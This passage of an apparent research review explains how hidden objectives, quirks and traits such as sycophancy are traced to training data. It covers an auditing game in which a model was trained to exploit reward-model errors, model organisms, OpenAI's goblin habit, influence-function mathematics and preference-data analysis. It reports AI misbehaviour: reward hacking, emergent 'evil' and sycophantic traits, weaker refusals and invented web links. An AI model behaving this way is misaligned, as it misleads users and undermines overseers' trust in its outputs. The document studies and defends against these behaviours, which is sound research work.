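The claim that the tool works without the training data also needs some qualification. The tool's training text did not include the planted documents, but both of its parts started as copies of the audited model, whose parameters those documents had already changed. Building the tool therefore requires access to those parameters, which Team 4 did not have. The choice of layer also mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model errors. When they used autoencoders for a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth used in their general evaluations, the output mentioned individual errors but not reward models. An auditor without the earlier research might well have chosen the later layer.

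The tool's descriptions can also be false. Given a couplet about a man and a carrot, it described a line about a white jacket, which the couplet did not contain. The researchers found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims which recur across neighbouring words are more often true. Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check than claims about the text. The tool might also infer things that the activation does not contain. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every word of a long transcript is impractical.

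For these reasons, the researchers use the tool mainly to suggest explanations, which they then check by other means. They checked one explanation against training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it began to answer. From this, the researchers guessed that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found examples like that. They would still need a retraining test to show how much of the behaviour those examples caused.

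### How much depends on the test model

All these success rates come from models that researchers trained to misbehave, often called model organisms. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily interpretability tools find it. They trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks: giving false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that nearly all the models showed it about equally often. Differences in how easy the quirk was to find were therefore unlikely to come from some models showing it more.

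One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using it found the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The average fell to 10.8% for models in which the researchers had mixed the quirk into the original preference-training data rather than adding it in a separate, later stage. These models are probably more realistic, because undesired behaviour in a commercial chatbot usually emerges during its ordinary training. The average was also low, at 16.3%, for models that had learned their quirks from another model's answers.

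Szablewski and colleagues also retrained some of the submarine models on synthetic examples, and the quirk was generally harder to find than in models trained on existing data. They tried this with only one quirk and did not identify which property of the synthetic data made the difference. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, the quirk became harder to find twice, became easier to find twice, and stayed about the same four times.

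The Anthropic audit may have been easier or harder than a realistic one. Marks and colleagues added the planted documents in a separate stage after Haiku's normal training, which may have made the objective easier to detect inside the model. But the documents were synthetic, and the submarine result suggests that synthetic data can make an objective harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters, did not test natural language autoencoders, and left sparse autoencoders out of their main results because they got so little from them. The 12% to 15% is best read as one tool's performance on one test model, and the rate could be very different for another model with the same objective.

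A replication of the audited model supports this. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents but used a different method for the later stages. Marks and colleagues got their model to reveal the reward-model errors 11.4% of the time by asking it to continue a text about the assistant. This almost never worked on the replica.

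The label of one feature in the replica, like those of the BERT neurons, depends on the corpus used to interpret it. Sheshadri and colleagues found the feature with an existing sparse autoencoder that was not trained on the planted documents. It became active whenever the model exploited an error, whether by recommending a film or adding unnecessary decimal places. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text. An investigator with only ordinary chat data might have labelled it "chemistry and technology", whereas the planted documents connected it to the Oxford study. The researchers do not know whether the feature would have led an auditor to the cause.

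The results of the data searches depend more on whether the data states the cause in words that someone would think to search for than on how easily tools can read the model. A keyword search doesn't involve the model at all. When OpenAI investigated why its models often mentioned goblins, which wasn't a planned test, the data contained the behaviour but not the reason for it.

### Following the goblins

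OpenAI first clearly noticed the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for "goblin" to be included in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not consider this especially alarming at the time.

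After the habit grew with GPT-5.4, the company compared groups of users. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called Nerdy had instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions alone could explain part of this difference, since they called for playful language.

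Next, OpenAI used the reinforcement learning records to compare how each reward had scored answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". This is a simple version of testing which concepts a preference signal favours. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Differences between tasks can't explain this result, because the comparison was within tasks, but the answers that mentioned goblins might also have been more playful in other ways that the reward favoured.

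The reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy instructions, so it did not by itself explain the goblins in responses without them. OpenAI tracked mentions in both kinds of response during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. Reusing the model's answers as fine-tuning data could then reinforce it. The search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

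To find out why its models mentioned goblins, OpenAI needed usage figures by personality, the answers the models wrote during training and the scores that each reward gave those answers. The fine-tuning data alone would not have explained the mentions.

### What outsiders could work out

People outside OpenAI learned about the problem from the public instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, gremlins and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. *Gizmodo's Never Talk About Goblins* raised the possibility that these were decoy words for detecting attempts to manipulate the model, but suggested that decoys would have been more random. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected other guesses, including that a model trying too hard to write well becomes fixated on a few tricks. It also reported that Arena, a site where people compare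 language models, had plotted the use of creature words across GPT versions and confirmed the trend. But its author tried for about an hour to get the models to mention a goblin in simple one-message chats, and none did.

Outsiders could therefore establish that the habit existed and roughly when it grew. While the Nerdy personality was available, they could also have compared its responses with the default personality's. This might have linked the habit to the Nerdy personality, but it would not have shown whether the instructions or the training was responsible, and outsiders had no access to the reward scores.

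After OpenAI published its explanation, a commenter on an online forum still wondered why the Nerdy reward had favoured goblins, and suggested a possible source. *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search* was a September 2025 post by the blogger Simon Willison about GPT-5's skill at searching the web. The guess relied on a resemblance and a plausible date. The phrase "Research Goblin" was distinctive, the blog was widely read by people interested in AI, and the post came two months before OpenAI noticed the pattern. The commenter withdrew the suggestion on learning that people had apparently been noticing goblins since April 2025, too early for the post to be the origin.

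OpenAI's account doesn't answer the commenter's question. OpenAI shows that the reward favoured creature words but doesn't explain why, and says only that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. It also doesn't give the share of the fine-tuning data that mentioned the creatures, or separate the effect of those examples from the direct spread of the Nerdy training's effects. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so both the reward and the recycled answers could have affected it. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models stop mentioning goblins, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

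## How is the influence of training examples on a concept calculated?

Influence functions score each training example by its estimated effect on a model's behaviour, so nobody has to guess which words to search for. In the usual version, the behaviour is a single output, and the highest scores often go to texts that merely share its wording. Newer methods estimate each example's effect on a concept direction instead. In fine-tuning experiments, these methods have been better at finding the data behind traits such as sycophancy, but the ones that need the least compute rely on rough approximations and sometimes fail.

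### The formula for a single output

Training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts a training example z. To find the influence of z, give it a small extra weight ε and work out which parameters would then be best:

θ(ε) minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Here n is the number of training examples. At the minimum, this total has a slope of zero with respect to every parameter. The slope has to stay at zero as ε changes, and that condition determines how the parameters move:

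dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If B measures the behaviour, as before, then its change follows from the movement of the parameters:

influence of z on B = −∇B · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, to reduce the loss. H, the Hessian, is a table of the curvature of the average training loss, meaning how fast its slope changes as the parameters move. Where the loss curves sharply, the rest of the training data limits how far the parameters move, and multiplying by the inverse H⁻¹ shrinks the movement accordingly. ∇B is the gradient of the behaviour. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so the influence is large when the example moves the parameters in a direction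 that raises B.

In a model with two parameters, the curvature might be 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Each unit of extra weight on a training example with the gradient (−1, −1) then moves the first parameter by 0.01 and the second by 1. If B rises by 1 per unit increase in either parameter, the influence is 1.01, and nearly all of it comes from the second parameter. Without the curvature term, the influence would be 2, with each parameter contributing half.

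A positive score here means giving the example more weight raises B. Removing the example amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so B should fall by about 1/n times the score. Papers use different sign conventions. Many take B to be the loss on some output, so an example that makes the output more likely gets a negative score. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) drops the minus sign because it estimates the effect of removing an example, not of adding weight to it.

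### Curvature in a large model

Statisticians devised influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training a language model before that point, and its loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions, so the Hessian H may have no inverse.

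*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) describes the common repair, which replaces H with G + λI. Here G is a related matrix that never has downward curvature, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number called the damping. The score then estimates how B would change if z had more weight while the model's parameters and predictions stayed close to their current values. A retraining test measures a different quantity because it doesn't limit how far the model can change. As λ increases, the curvature matters less, and for a very large λ the ranking depends only on how well the two gradients line up.

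The other obstacle is the size of H, which has 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. A popular approximation called K-FAC handles each layer separately and builds that layer's block of H from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two tables have 2 million in total. EK-FAC refines this method.

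Setting H to the identity takes even less computation, but it ignores curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues compared this shortcut with K-FAC and with TrackStar, another approximation, on small language models that they had trained with and without particular grammatical constructions and facts. K-FAC was best at finding the sentences that contained the grammatical constructions, TrackStar was best for the facts, and the identity was consistently the weakest.

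### Why one output leads to similar wording

Suppose a chatbot answers, "What a brilliant plan! Your bakery will be a huge success." The usual choice of B is the log-probability of that answer, which is a sum over its words:

log p(answer | prompt) = Σₜ log p(wordₜ | prompt, earlier words)

∇B is then also a sum, and "bakery" contributes to it just as "brilliant" does. A training text about bakeries may affect many of the same parameters and so get a high score without containing any flattery, because the formula doesn't treat the flattery differently from the other words.

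Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar pattern with facts such as Paris being the capital of France. Among the ten most influential Wikipedia sentences for each fact, 66% named only one of the two places or people involved, and 19% named both. Sentences that name only Paris may still be relevant, since they are far more common and may teach the model which answers are likely in general. But 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attributed this to having scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

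Researchers disagree about how much influence scores depend on wording. Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, and Sindlinger and colleagues say that study shows that surface features drive the scores. Dixon and colleagues cite the same study for the opposite conclusion, because texts about human survival strongly influenced an answer about shutting down an AI despite sharing few words with it. Model size may explain the difference. Sindlinger and colleagues used small models, and they note that larger models seem to be influenced by more abstract texts.

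One remedy is to compare two outputs that differ mainly in the concept. Dixon and colleagues complete the prompt "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall" with either "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". They take the difference between the two log-probabilities per token, find its gradient, and average the gradients over many prompts. Averaging tends to cancel out features peculiar to one prompt and keep what the giraffe completions have in common. They use the resulting scores to pick good examples for steering, not to trace a behaviour to training data. Sindlinger and colleagues found that they needed a similar comparison for sentences with "himself" or "anymore". Using the correct sentence alone did not reliably lead to training sentences with the same construction, so they needed to subtract the influence on an incorrect version.

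### Replacing the output with a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, take the words of the output out of the query. Let a(x) be the model's activation at a chosen layer when it processes a test text x, and let v be a concept direction. They set

B = v · a(x)

and the influence formula becomes

influence of z on v = −∇(v · a(x)) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Only the first term is new. The investigator chooses the direction v in advance and can take it from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The test text still determines where in the model's activity the concept is measured. For the test text, Kowal and colleagues use the fine-tuned model's answers that a separate language model rated as showing the trait most strongly, and they average the gradient over several of these answers.

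Their experiments use persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits. The term comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) builds a persona vector much as Yang and colleagues built their sycophancy direction, but uses whole answers that do or don't show a persona instead of single answer letters.

Concept Influence estimates which examples push the model along v, but it doesn't show which data originally gave the model that direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions form early in pretraining, and that directions taken from those early checkpoints still steer the model after post-training. So if a batch of fine-tuning data makes a chatbot flattering, it may be strengthening a direction that came from the pretraining text. An investigator who scored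 only the fine-tuning data would then miss the pretraining text that produced the direction.

### Two shortcuts and their assumptions

Computing gradients for every training example is slow. Kowal and colleagues use both exact steps and substitutions to show how two much faster scores relate to Concept Influence.

The exact part is the chain rule. Write J(x) for the Jacobian, a table of how each activation for text x changes with each parameter, and g for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Then ∇(v · a(x)) = J(x)ᵀv, and ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀg for the parameters up to the chosen layer. (Later parameters can't change an activation that comes before them.) If the calculation uses only the parameters up to that layer, this gives

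influence of z on v = −v · J(x) H⁻¹ J(z)ᵀ g

From here on, each step replaces something instead of deriving it. Setting H to the identity leaves −v · J(x)J(z)ᵀ g. The product J(x)J(z)ᵀ describes how a change learned from the training example carries over to the test text. Kowal and colleagues set this to the identity too, and are left with

−v · g

This calculation treats what the model learns from each training example as carrying over in full, whether the example is a recipe or a piece of code. The formula no longer includes the test text.

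The next substitution removes the gradient. Since g points in the direction that raises the loss, −g points where training would push the activations. Let p be the training prompt, y the training answer and y′ the answer that the model would give by itself. Training draws the model away from y′ and towards y, so it is plausible to replace −g with the difference between the two activations, up to a positive constant. The result is Projection Difference, a score that *Persona Vectors* had already proposed:

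Projection Difference = v · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)]

Leaving out the model's own answer gives the simplest score of all:

Vector Filter = v · a(p, y)

The published derivation reverses a sign twice. The paper's general formula includes the minus sign, but its formula for Concept Influence omits it and, taken literally, would give negative scores to examples that strengthen the concept. Later the paper makes g proportional to a(p, y) − a(p, y′), which can hold only if the constant is negative, because g points away from the training answer. The two reversals cancel, so a positive Projection Difference does mean that training should push the model towards the concept.

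Kowal and colleagues call both scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence. The term is generous, because the derivation doesn't bound the error of any substitution, and replacing a gradient with a difference between activations is closer to an analogy than to an approximation. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the scores work.

A made-up example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose activations have only two dimensions and the sycophancy direction is v = (0.8, 0.6). A developer scores three training items:

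| Training item | Activation for the training answer | Activation for the model's own answer | Vector Filter | Projection Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply praising a business plan | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Gushing wedding speech | (4, 3) | (5, 2) | 5.0 | −0.2 |
| Maths answer that accepts a student's wrong objection | (1, 0) | (−2, −1) | 0.8 | 3.0 |

For the maths answer, the difference between the activations is (3, 1), and 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0. Vector Filter ranks the speech first and the maths answer last, while Projection Difference ranks them the other way round. The speech is full of praise, but the model would have written a more gushing one, so training on it might tone the model down slightly. The maths answer hardly resembles flattery, but the model would otherwise have corrected the student.

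### Removing the highest-scoring examples

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores with four fine-tuning datasets, each half benign and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school maths problems. Training on such data can cause emergent misalignment. In one maths problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The correct total is 72, but the bad answer doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets 144.

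The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had a language model rate the results for "evil" and sycophancy from 0 to 100. Then they ranked the training examples by each method and trained again without the highest-ranked ones. They also trained on only the highest-ranked examples.

For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Removing the examples it ranked highest reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples, as ranked by several of the methods, could produce a more evil model than training on everything. With insecure code, Kowal and colleagues got an evil score of around 10% from the selected subset, compared with about 1% from the full dataset. Some increase is unsurprising, because half of the full dataset was benign and diluted the rest, but the result does show that a small part of a dataset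 can have an effect that isn't apparent after training on the whole dataset.

The simpler scores did well when the fine-tuning data resembled the behaviour, as with opinions or medical advice. They were less reliable on the maths mistakes, where Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. We would expect this from the made-up example, since a wrong sum does not look evil. For sycophancy in Qwen, however, Projection Difference did better than Concept Influence on the opinions and the medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic, at about 5%, so it helped to subtract what the model would have said anyway.

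The shortcuts are much faster. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter and 142 with Projection Difference, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. If the time grows in proportion to the data, a million examples would take about 16 hours with Vector Filter and nearly two weeks with Concept Influence. The times for the two slower methods also leave out calculating the inverse curvature, which takes a lot of computation. The shortcuts need only the original model, so a developer can use them to screen data before fine-tuning, whereas the gradient methods in these experiments started from a model that was already fine-tuned.

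The choice of query affects the ranking a lot. Ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence use the same curvature and training gradients, but their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets. The two shortcuts, which share Concept Influence's direction v, generally agreed more closely with it than with ordinary influence functions.

### Adding up influence by feature

A ranked list of examples still leaves a person to guess what the top ones have in common. Kowal and colleagues instead grouped the examples with a sparse autoencoder, and added up the influence of all the examples in which a given feature was active:

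influence of feature k = Σ influence of z on v, over every z in which k is active

This was tested on an answer in which the fine-tuned Qwen recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. With ordinary influence functions, the top features were about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With Concept Influence, they were about slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories and crime, and these features' influence came almost entirely from the bad half of the data. The top feature's score was nearly 2,000 times as high under Concept Influence, but that ratio means little because the two methods measure changes in different quantities.

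Kowal and colleagues also removed groups of examples and retrained, starting with the group for the most influential feature. Removing groups chosen by Concept Influence reduced the evil trait more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence functions, especially when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. Concept Influence also concentrated influence in fewer features. The top fifth of features covered about 70% of the examples, compared with about 50% for ordinary influence functions.

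This comes closer to concept attribution than a list of documents does, but it has two weaknesses. The autoencoder belonged to one of Google's Gemma models, not to Qwen, so its features sort the training text into topics but don't show how Qwen represents those topics. Adding up individual scores also ignores interactions between examples.

### Ordinary fine-tuning data

OpenAssistant Conversations, or OASST1, is a more realistic test. Volunteers wrote it to train assistants, and only about 2% to 3% of it is toxic. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2 7B on the English part. The model's score on a test of following instructions over several turns rose from 38 to 67, but its evil score also rose, from about 0.5 to 2.3. They then ranked the data by each method and trained on only the safest examples. Vector Filter, the crudest method, gave the best result. The model trained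 on its safest 5% of the data also scored 67 on the instruction test, and its evil score was 0.8.

That result is useful to anyone preparing a dataset, but it is weaker evidence about causes. A model trained on 5% of the data has also had much less training, which could explain some of its lower evil score, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on a random 5%. All the evil scores are also very low on a scale of 100.

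Other filtering experiments have had mixed results. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied OLMo 2 7B, which had learned to comply with some harmful requests during preference training. It used probes to identify the responsible examples, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behaviour. But *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested probes, a language-model judge and variants of Goodfire's methods on broad behaviours learned during supervised fine-tuning, and these methods often did worse than removing data at random.

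The difference may arise because a habit of complying with certain requests depends on a limited set of examples, whereas a broad trait is supported by examples throughout the dataset, and enough of them remain after filtering to teach it.

### Concepts without critical examples

An early study of image models came to a similar conclusion. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They chose two concepts, snakes and "high–low frequency", which means a boundary between a finely patterned area and a smooth one. For each concept, they trained a probe on a hidden layer and used the probe's prediction as B. Concept Influence used much the same idea three years later.

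To calculate the scores they used TRAK, a method from 2023 that makes gradients shorter. It multiplies each gradient by a table P of random numbers, which compresses millions of entries into a much smaller number while roughly preserving how well any two gradients line up. Apart from the sign convention, the influence formula then becomes

(P∇B) · H_P⁻¹ (P∇L(z))

where H_P is a correspondingly small version of H. Researchers can store the compressed gradients and reuse them for any number of queries. Konz and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 classifiers trained from different random seeds, though 5 gave similar results.

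The top-scoring images made sense: for snakes, those at an early layer had snake-like textures, and those at deeper layers showed whole snakes. Konz and colleagues then removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images, retrained the classifiers and trained new probes on the layer where both concepts had been easiest to detect. Even without the top 10,000 images, roughly 8% of the training set, the probes were as accurate as before. Konz and colleagues conclude that removing the images did not change where in the network the concept was learned, and that the classifiers had learned it from many images rather than a few special ones.

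There are other possible explanations. TRAK may have picked the wrong images, and they tried no other attribution method. They trained every new probe on the original labelled images of the concept, including those they had removed from the classifier's training data. A probe may be able to recognise snakes from a classifier's good general features for textures and outlines, even if the classifier learned little from snake images. They also tested the high–low frequency probes on only 20 images, so a modest drop in accuracy would have been hard to see.

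### Tracing one component of a language model

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) found that influential examples could affect how soon a model learns something without affecting whether the model learns it at all. The study looked at induction heads, small components of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If "Carlos Mendoza" has appeared in a text and "Carlos" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Mendoza" next.

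Their method changes the influence formula so that B measures how well the head does its job and all three terms use only the head's own parameters. Restricting the parameters makes H much smaller. It also means that an example's influence includes only its effect on that head, not its other effects on the model.

Chen and colleagues worked with four Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters. They scored all the training data from the period in which the heads emerge, then repeated that part of training with the highest-scoring examples (at most 10% of the data) either deleted or duplicated. Deleting them delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads appear sooner. Deleting or duplicating random examples had almost no effect. Many of the top examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX source and lists of database entries, and one was the letters "Aczg"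 repeated over and over.

But the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the top examples. They kept developing even when the researchers randomly masked 95% of the examples in a stretch of training. Influential examples made the heads develop faster, so a retraining test that stopped early would have made the top examples look essential. The data as a whole contained enough repetition to produce the heads anyway.

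The researchers also tested whether the effect came from the particular documents or from the pattern they shared. They had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 examples and write programs to generate new text with the same structure. Adding this text made the heads 10% to 16% stronger by the end of the training period. Patterns drawn from the smallest model also worked on the largest, and did so better than patterns drawn from the largest model itself (9.8% against 2.6%). So the effect did not depend on the original documents, which is good evidence that the concept of repetition was responsible.

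Induction heads rely on other heads earlier in the network, but a score for one component in isolation does not count data that helped by building those earlier heads. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path, but decided that this would be too noisy and would make it unclear which head the data had acted on. They also applied the method to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, where they inspected the top examples but did not retrain the models. For some sparse-autoencoder features, they applied the method but give only illustrative examples.

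### Separating the concepts in one image

The problem with single outputs is especially clear in image generators, since one picture can combine several concepts. If a model draws Pikachu in pencil, ordinary attribution tends to find other pencil drawings, but the character's owner would want to know which images the model learned to draw Pikachu from.

Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, developed a method for diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise in a noisy picture and create new pictures by removing noise step by step. They isolate a concept by comparing two predictions for the same noisy picture x:

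direction for Pikachu = e(x, "pencil drawing of Pikachu") − e(x, "pencil drawing")

Here, e is the noise the model predicts for a given prompt. The shared pencil style largely cancels out, much as the prompt does in the giraffe comparison. Park and colleagues build B from this direction. In the formula's other gradient, they replace the usual training loss with one that measures the pull towards a particular training image, because the usual loss gives very noisy gradients in diffusion models.

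One simple test used a model trained on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, which then drew a red triangle. The new method ranked the training images by their influence on each concept. Of the top ten images for shape, 80% were triangles, and of the top ten for colour, 90% were red. Two earlier methods, which score the picture as a whole, found only triangles, all of them blue because the training data had no red ones. When the model drew combinations from its training data, the earlier methods did just as well as the new one, because an image that resembles the whole picture usually contains each of its concepts.

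The results were similar for photographs of faces. Park and colleagues left all smiling men with glasses out of the training data. For generated pictures of such men, the new method's top images had the right attribute 97% of the time, compared with 67% for the best earlier method. For combinations of attributes that were in the training data, the earlier method did slightly better, at 96% compared with 92%.

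These tests check only whether the retrieved images contain the concept, but another test arguably measures causes better. Researchers taught a frozen image generator a new word from a few example pictures, then mixed those pictures with 100,000 others. Across 48 such cases, the share of the examples that appeared in the top ten rose from 4% with plain TRAK to 95.5% with the full method. Only about a third of the improvement came from the new loss functions. The rest came from making the calculation more stable, by adding noise in a repeatable way and scaling the gradients at each noise level to the same length. However, the pictures shaped only the new word, not the generator's own parameters, and finding the source of a concept that a model learned among millions of images could be much harder.

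A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then bases its answer on those predictions alone. Each concept is already an output of the model, so the ordinary influence formula applies directly and there is no need to search for a concept direction. However, every training example needs labels for its concepts. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses influence functions to approximate how such a model would change if its data were edited, without retraining it.

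## What does labelling the training data by concept make possible?

Labelling training data by concept lets a developer predict what a model will learn and change the training in advance. In one trial on a large preference dataset, the predictions were accurate for concepts found throughout the data and less accurate for behaviours tied to one kind of prompt. Developers can also build the labels into the model and calculate how much each named concept contributed to each output. This calculation is exact for the model's last step, but it doesn't show which training texts taught the model those concepts.

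### A reward as a sum of concepts

Preference training reduces everything that makes one answer better than another to a single number, the reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat this number as a sum of terms for separate concepts, some of which nobody meant to reward. They start from a known result about training that raises a reward r while penalising departures from the original model. The ideal outcome is a model that gives answer y to prompt x with probability

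p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to its old behaviour. If the rewarded concepts are statistically independent, the reward splits into

r(x, y) = log c₁(x, y) + log c₂(x, y) + …

where each c is a score between 0 and 1 for how clearly the answer expresses one concept. Suppose two answers are equally likely before training and differ only in flattery, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and β is 0.5. After training, the model gives the flattering answer (0.8 / 0.4)^(1/0.5) = 4 times as often as the other one. This happens even if the people who chose between answers were trying to reward helpfulness and the helpful answers just happened to flatter.

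### Finding the concepts before training

A preference dataset records only which of two answers was chosen, so a developer has to work out the concepts from the answers. Bhalla and colleagues did this for Dolci, the open post-training data for OLMo 3, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that were more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. Each of these concepts gives a hypothesis about what the model will learn.

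Single features are often too narrow to represent a behaviour, so the researchers combined features that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 groups. They also sorted the answer pairs into 512 clusters by content, using the features active in either answer and ignoring which answer won. If they had sorted the pairs by the difference between the two answers, the test would only have recovered their own sorting.

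For each answer pair and each feature group, they then calculated

u = (features active only in the chosen answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / (features in the group)

A feature counts as active if it responds to more than 1% of an answer's tokens. If a group has 20 features, of which 7 are active only in the chosen answer and 1 only in the rejected answer, u is 0.3. The effect for a cluster of pairs is the average u inside the cluster minus the average outside it:

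Δ = ū_in − ū_out

Subtracting the outside average matters because chosen answers may be longer in general, which would make many features look preferred. If u averages 0.3 for answers about business plans and 0.05 elsewhere, Δ is 0.25. To judge whether a difference of that size could be chance, the researchers used Welch's statistic:

z = Δ / √(s²_in / n_in + s²_out / n_out)

where s² is the variance of u and n is the number of pairs. The statistic assumes that the pairs are independent, but many share a topic or a template, so it can exaggerate the evidence. The researchers therefore calculated Δ separately for two halves of the data and kept only effects with the same sign in both. About half of all chance effects would pass that check, and 814 groups and 512 clusters make more than 400,000 combinations. Their ranking is a stronger safeguard, since it uses the smaller of the two effects.

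Like Projection Difference, this test compares two answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't require anyone to choose a concept in advance. It can only find concepts that the features detect in the answers, so it would probably miss a trait like the preference for owls that a model picked up from plain numbers.

A second version of the test starts with prompts that share a theme and identifies which concepts appear more in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. This is useful for behaviours that are good in one setting and bad in another. A dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests looks much the same overall as one that also rewards refusing harmless requests, and only a comparison by prompt can distinguish them.

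### What Dolci taught

Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and comparing its answers before and after preference training. The first version of the test predicted the changes in the feature groups very well (R² = 0.9). The version that starts from prompts did less well (R² = 0.58). The researchers expected this because many of its clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data. The prompts for this check also came from Dolci, so the results don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

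One prediction was that the model would become less safe, because the chosen answer in many pairs complied with an unsafe request. Preference training did make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The same happened in three other models with up to 70 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on a different preference dataset. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general decline in refusals.

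The search by prompt found stranger patterns. Some pairs rewarded flattering answers to speculative physics questions, some rewarded fan fiction on taboo subjects, and some rewarded knowledge of the tests researchers use to evaluate models. On sensitive subjects, such as recovering from a problem at work, the chosen answers had more web links than the rejected ones. The trained model learned to add more links too, and nearly all the links it gave were invented. All four behaviours increased after preference training.

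This is better evidence than a search for texts that resemble a behaviour, because the researchers made the prediction from the data and then trained a model to test it. It still doesn't prove that a particular set of pairs caused each change, and the researchers had to alter the training to show that.

### Four ways to change the lesson

Bhalla and colleagues compare four interventions that developers can use if they don't want a model to learn a concept. All four aim to remove the concept's term from the reward, or to account for it in some way that doesn't require the model to change. For flattery, they would work as follows:

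| Intervention | What the developer does during training | Why the model should learn less flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes examples or tokens that express flattery | Flattery no longer predicts which answer wins |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction to flatter, and drops it after training | The instruction already accounts for the flattery |
| Activation steering | Adds the flattery direction, and stops after training | The steered model already flatters, so its parameters need to change less |
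| Reward shaping | Subtracts a flattery score from the reward | Flattery no longer earns a higher reward |

Reward shaping has the simplest formula:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

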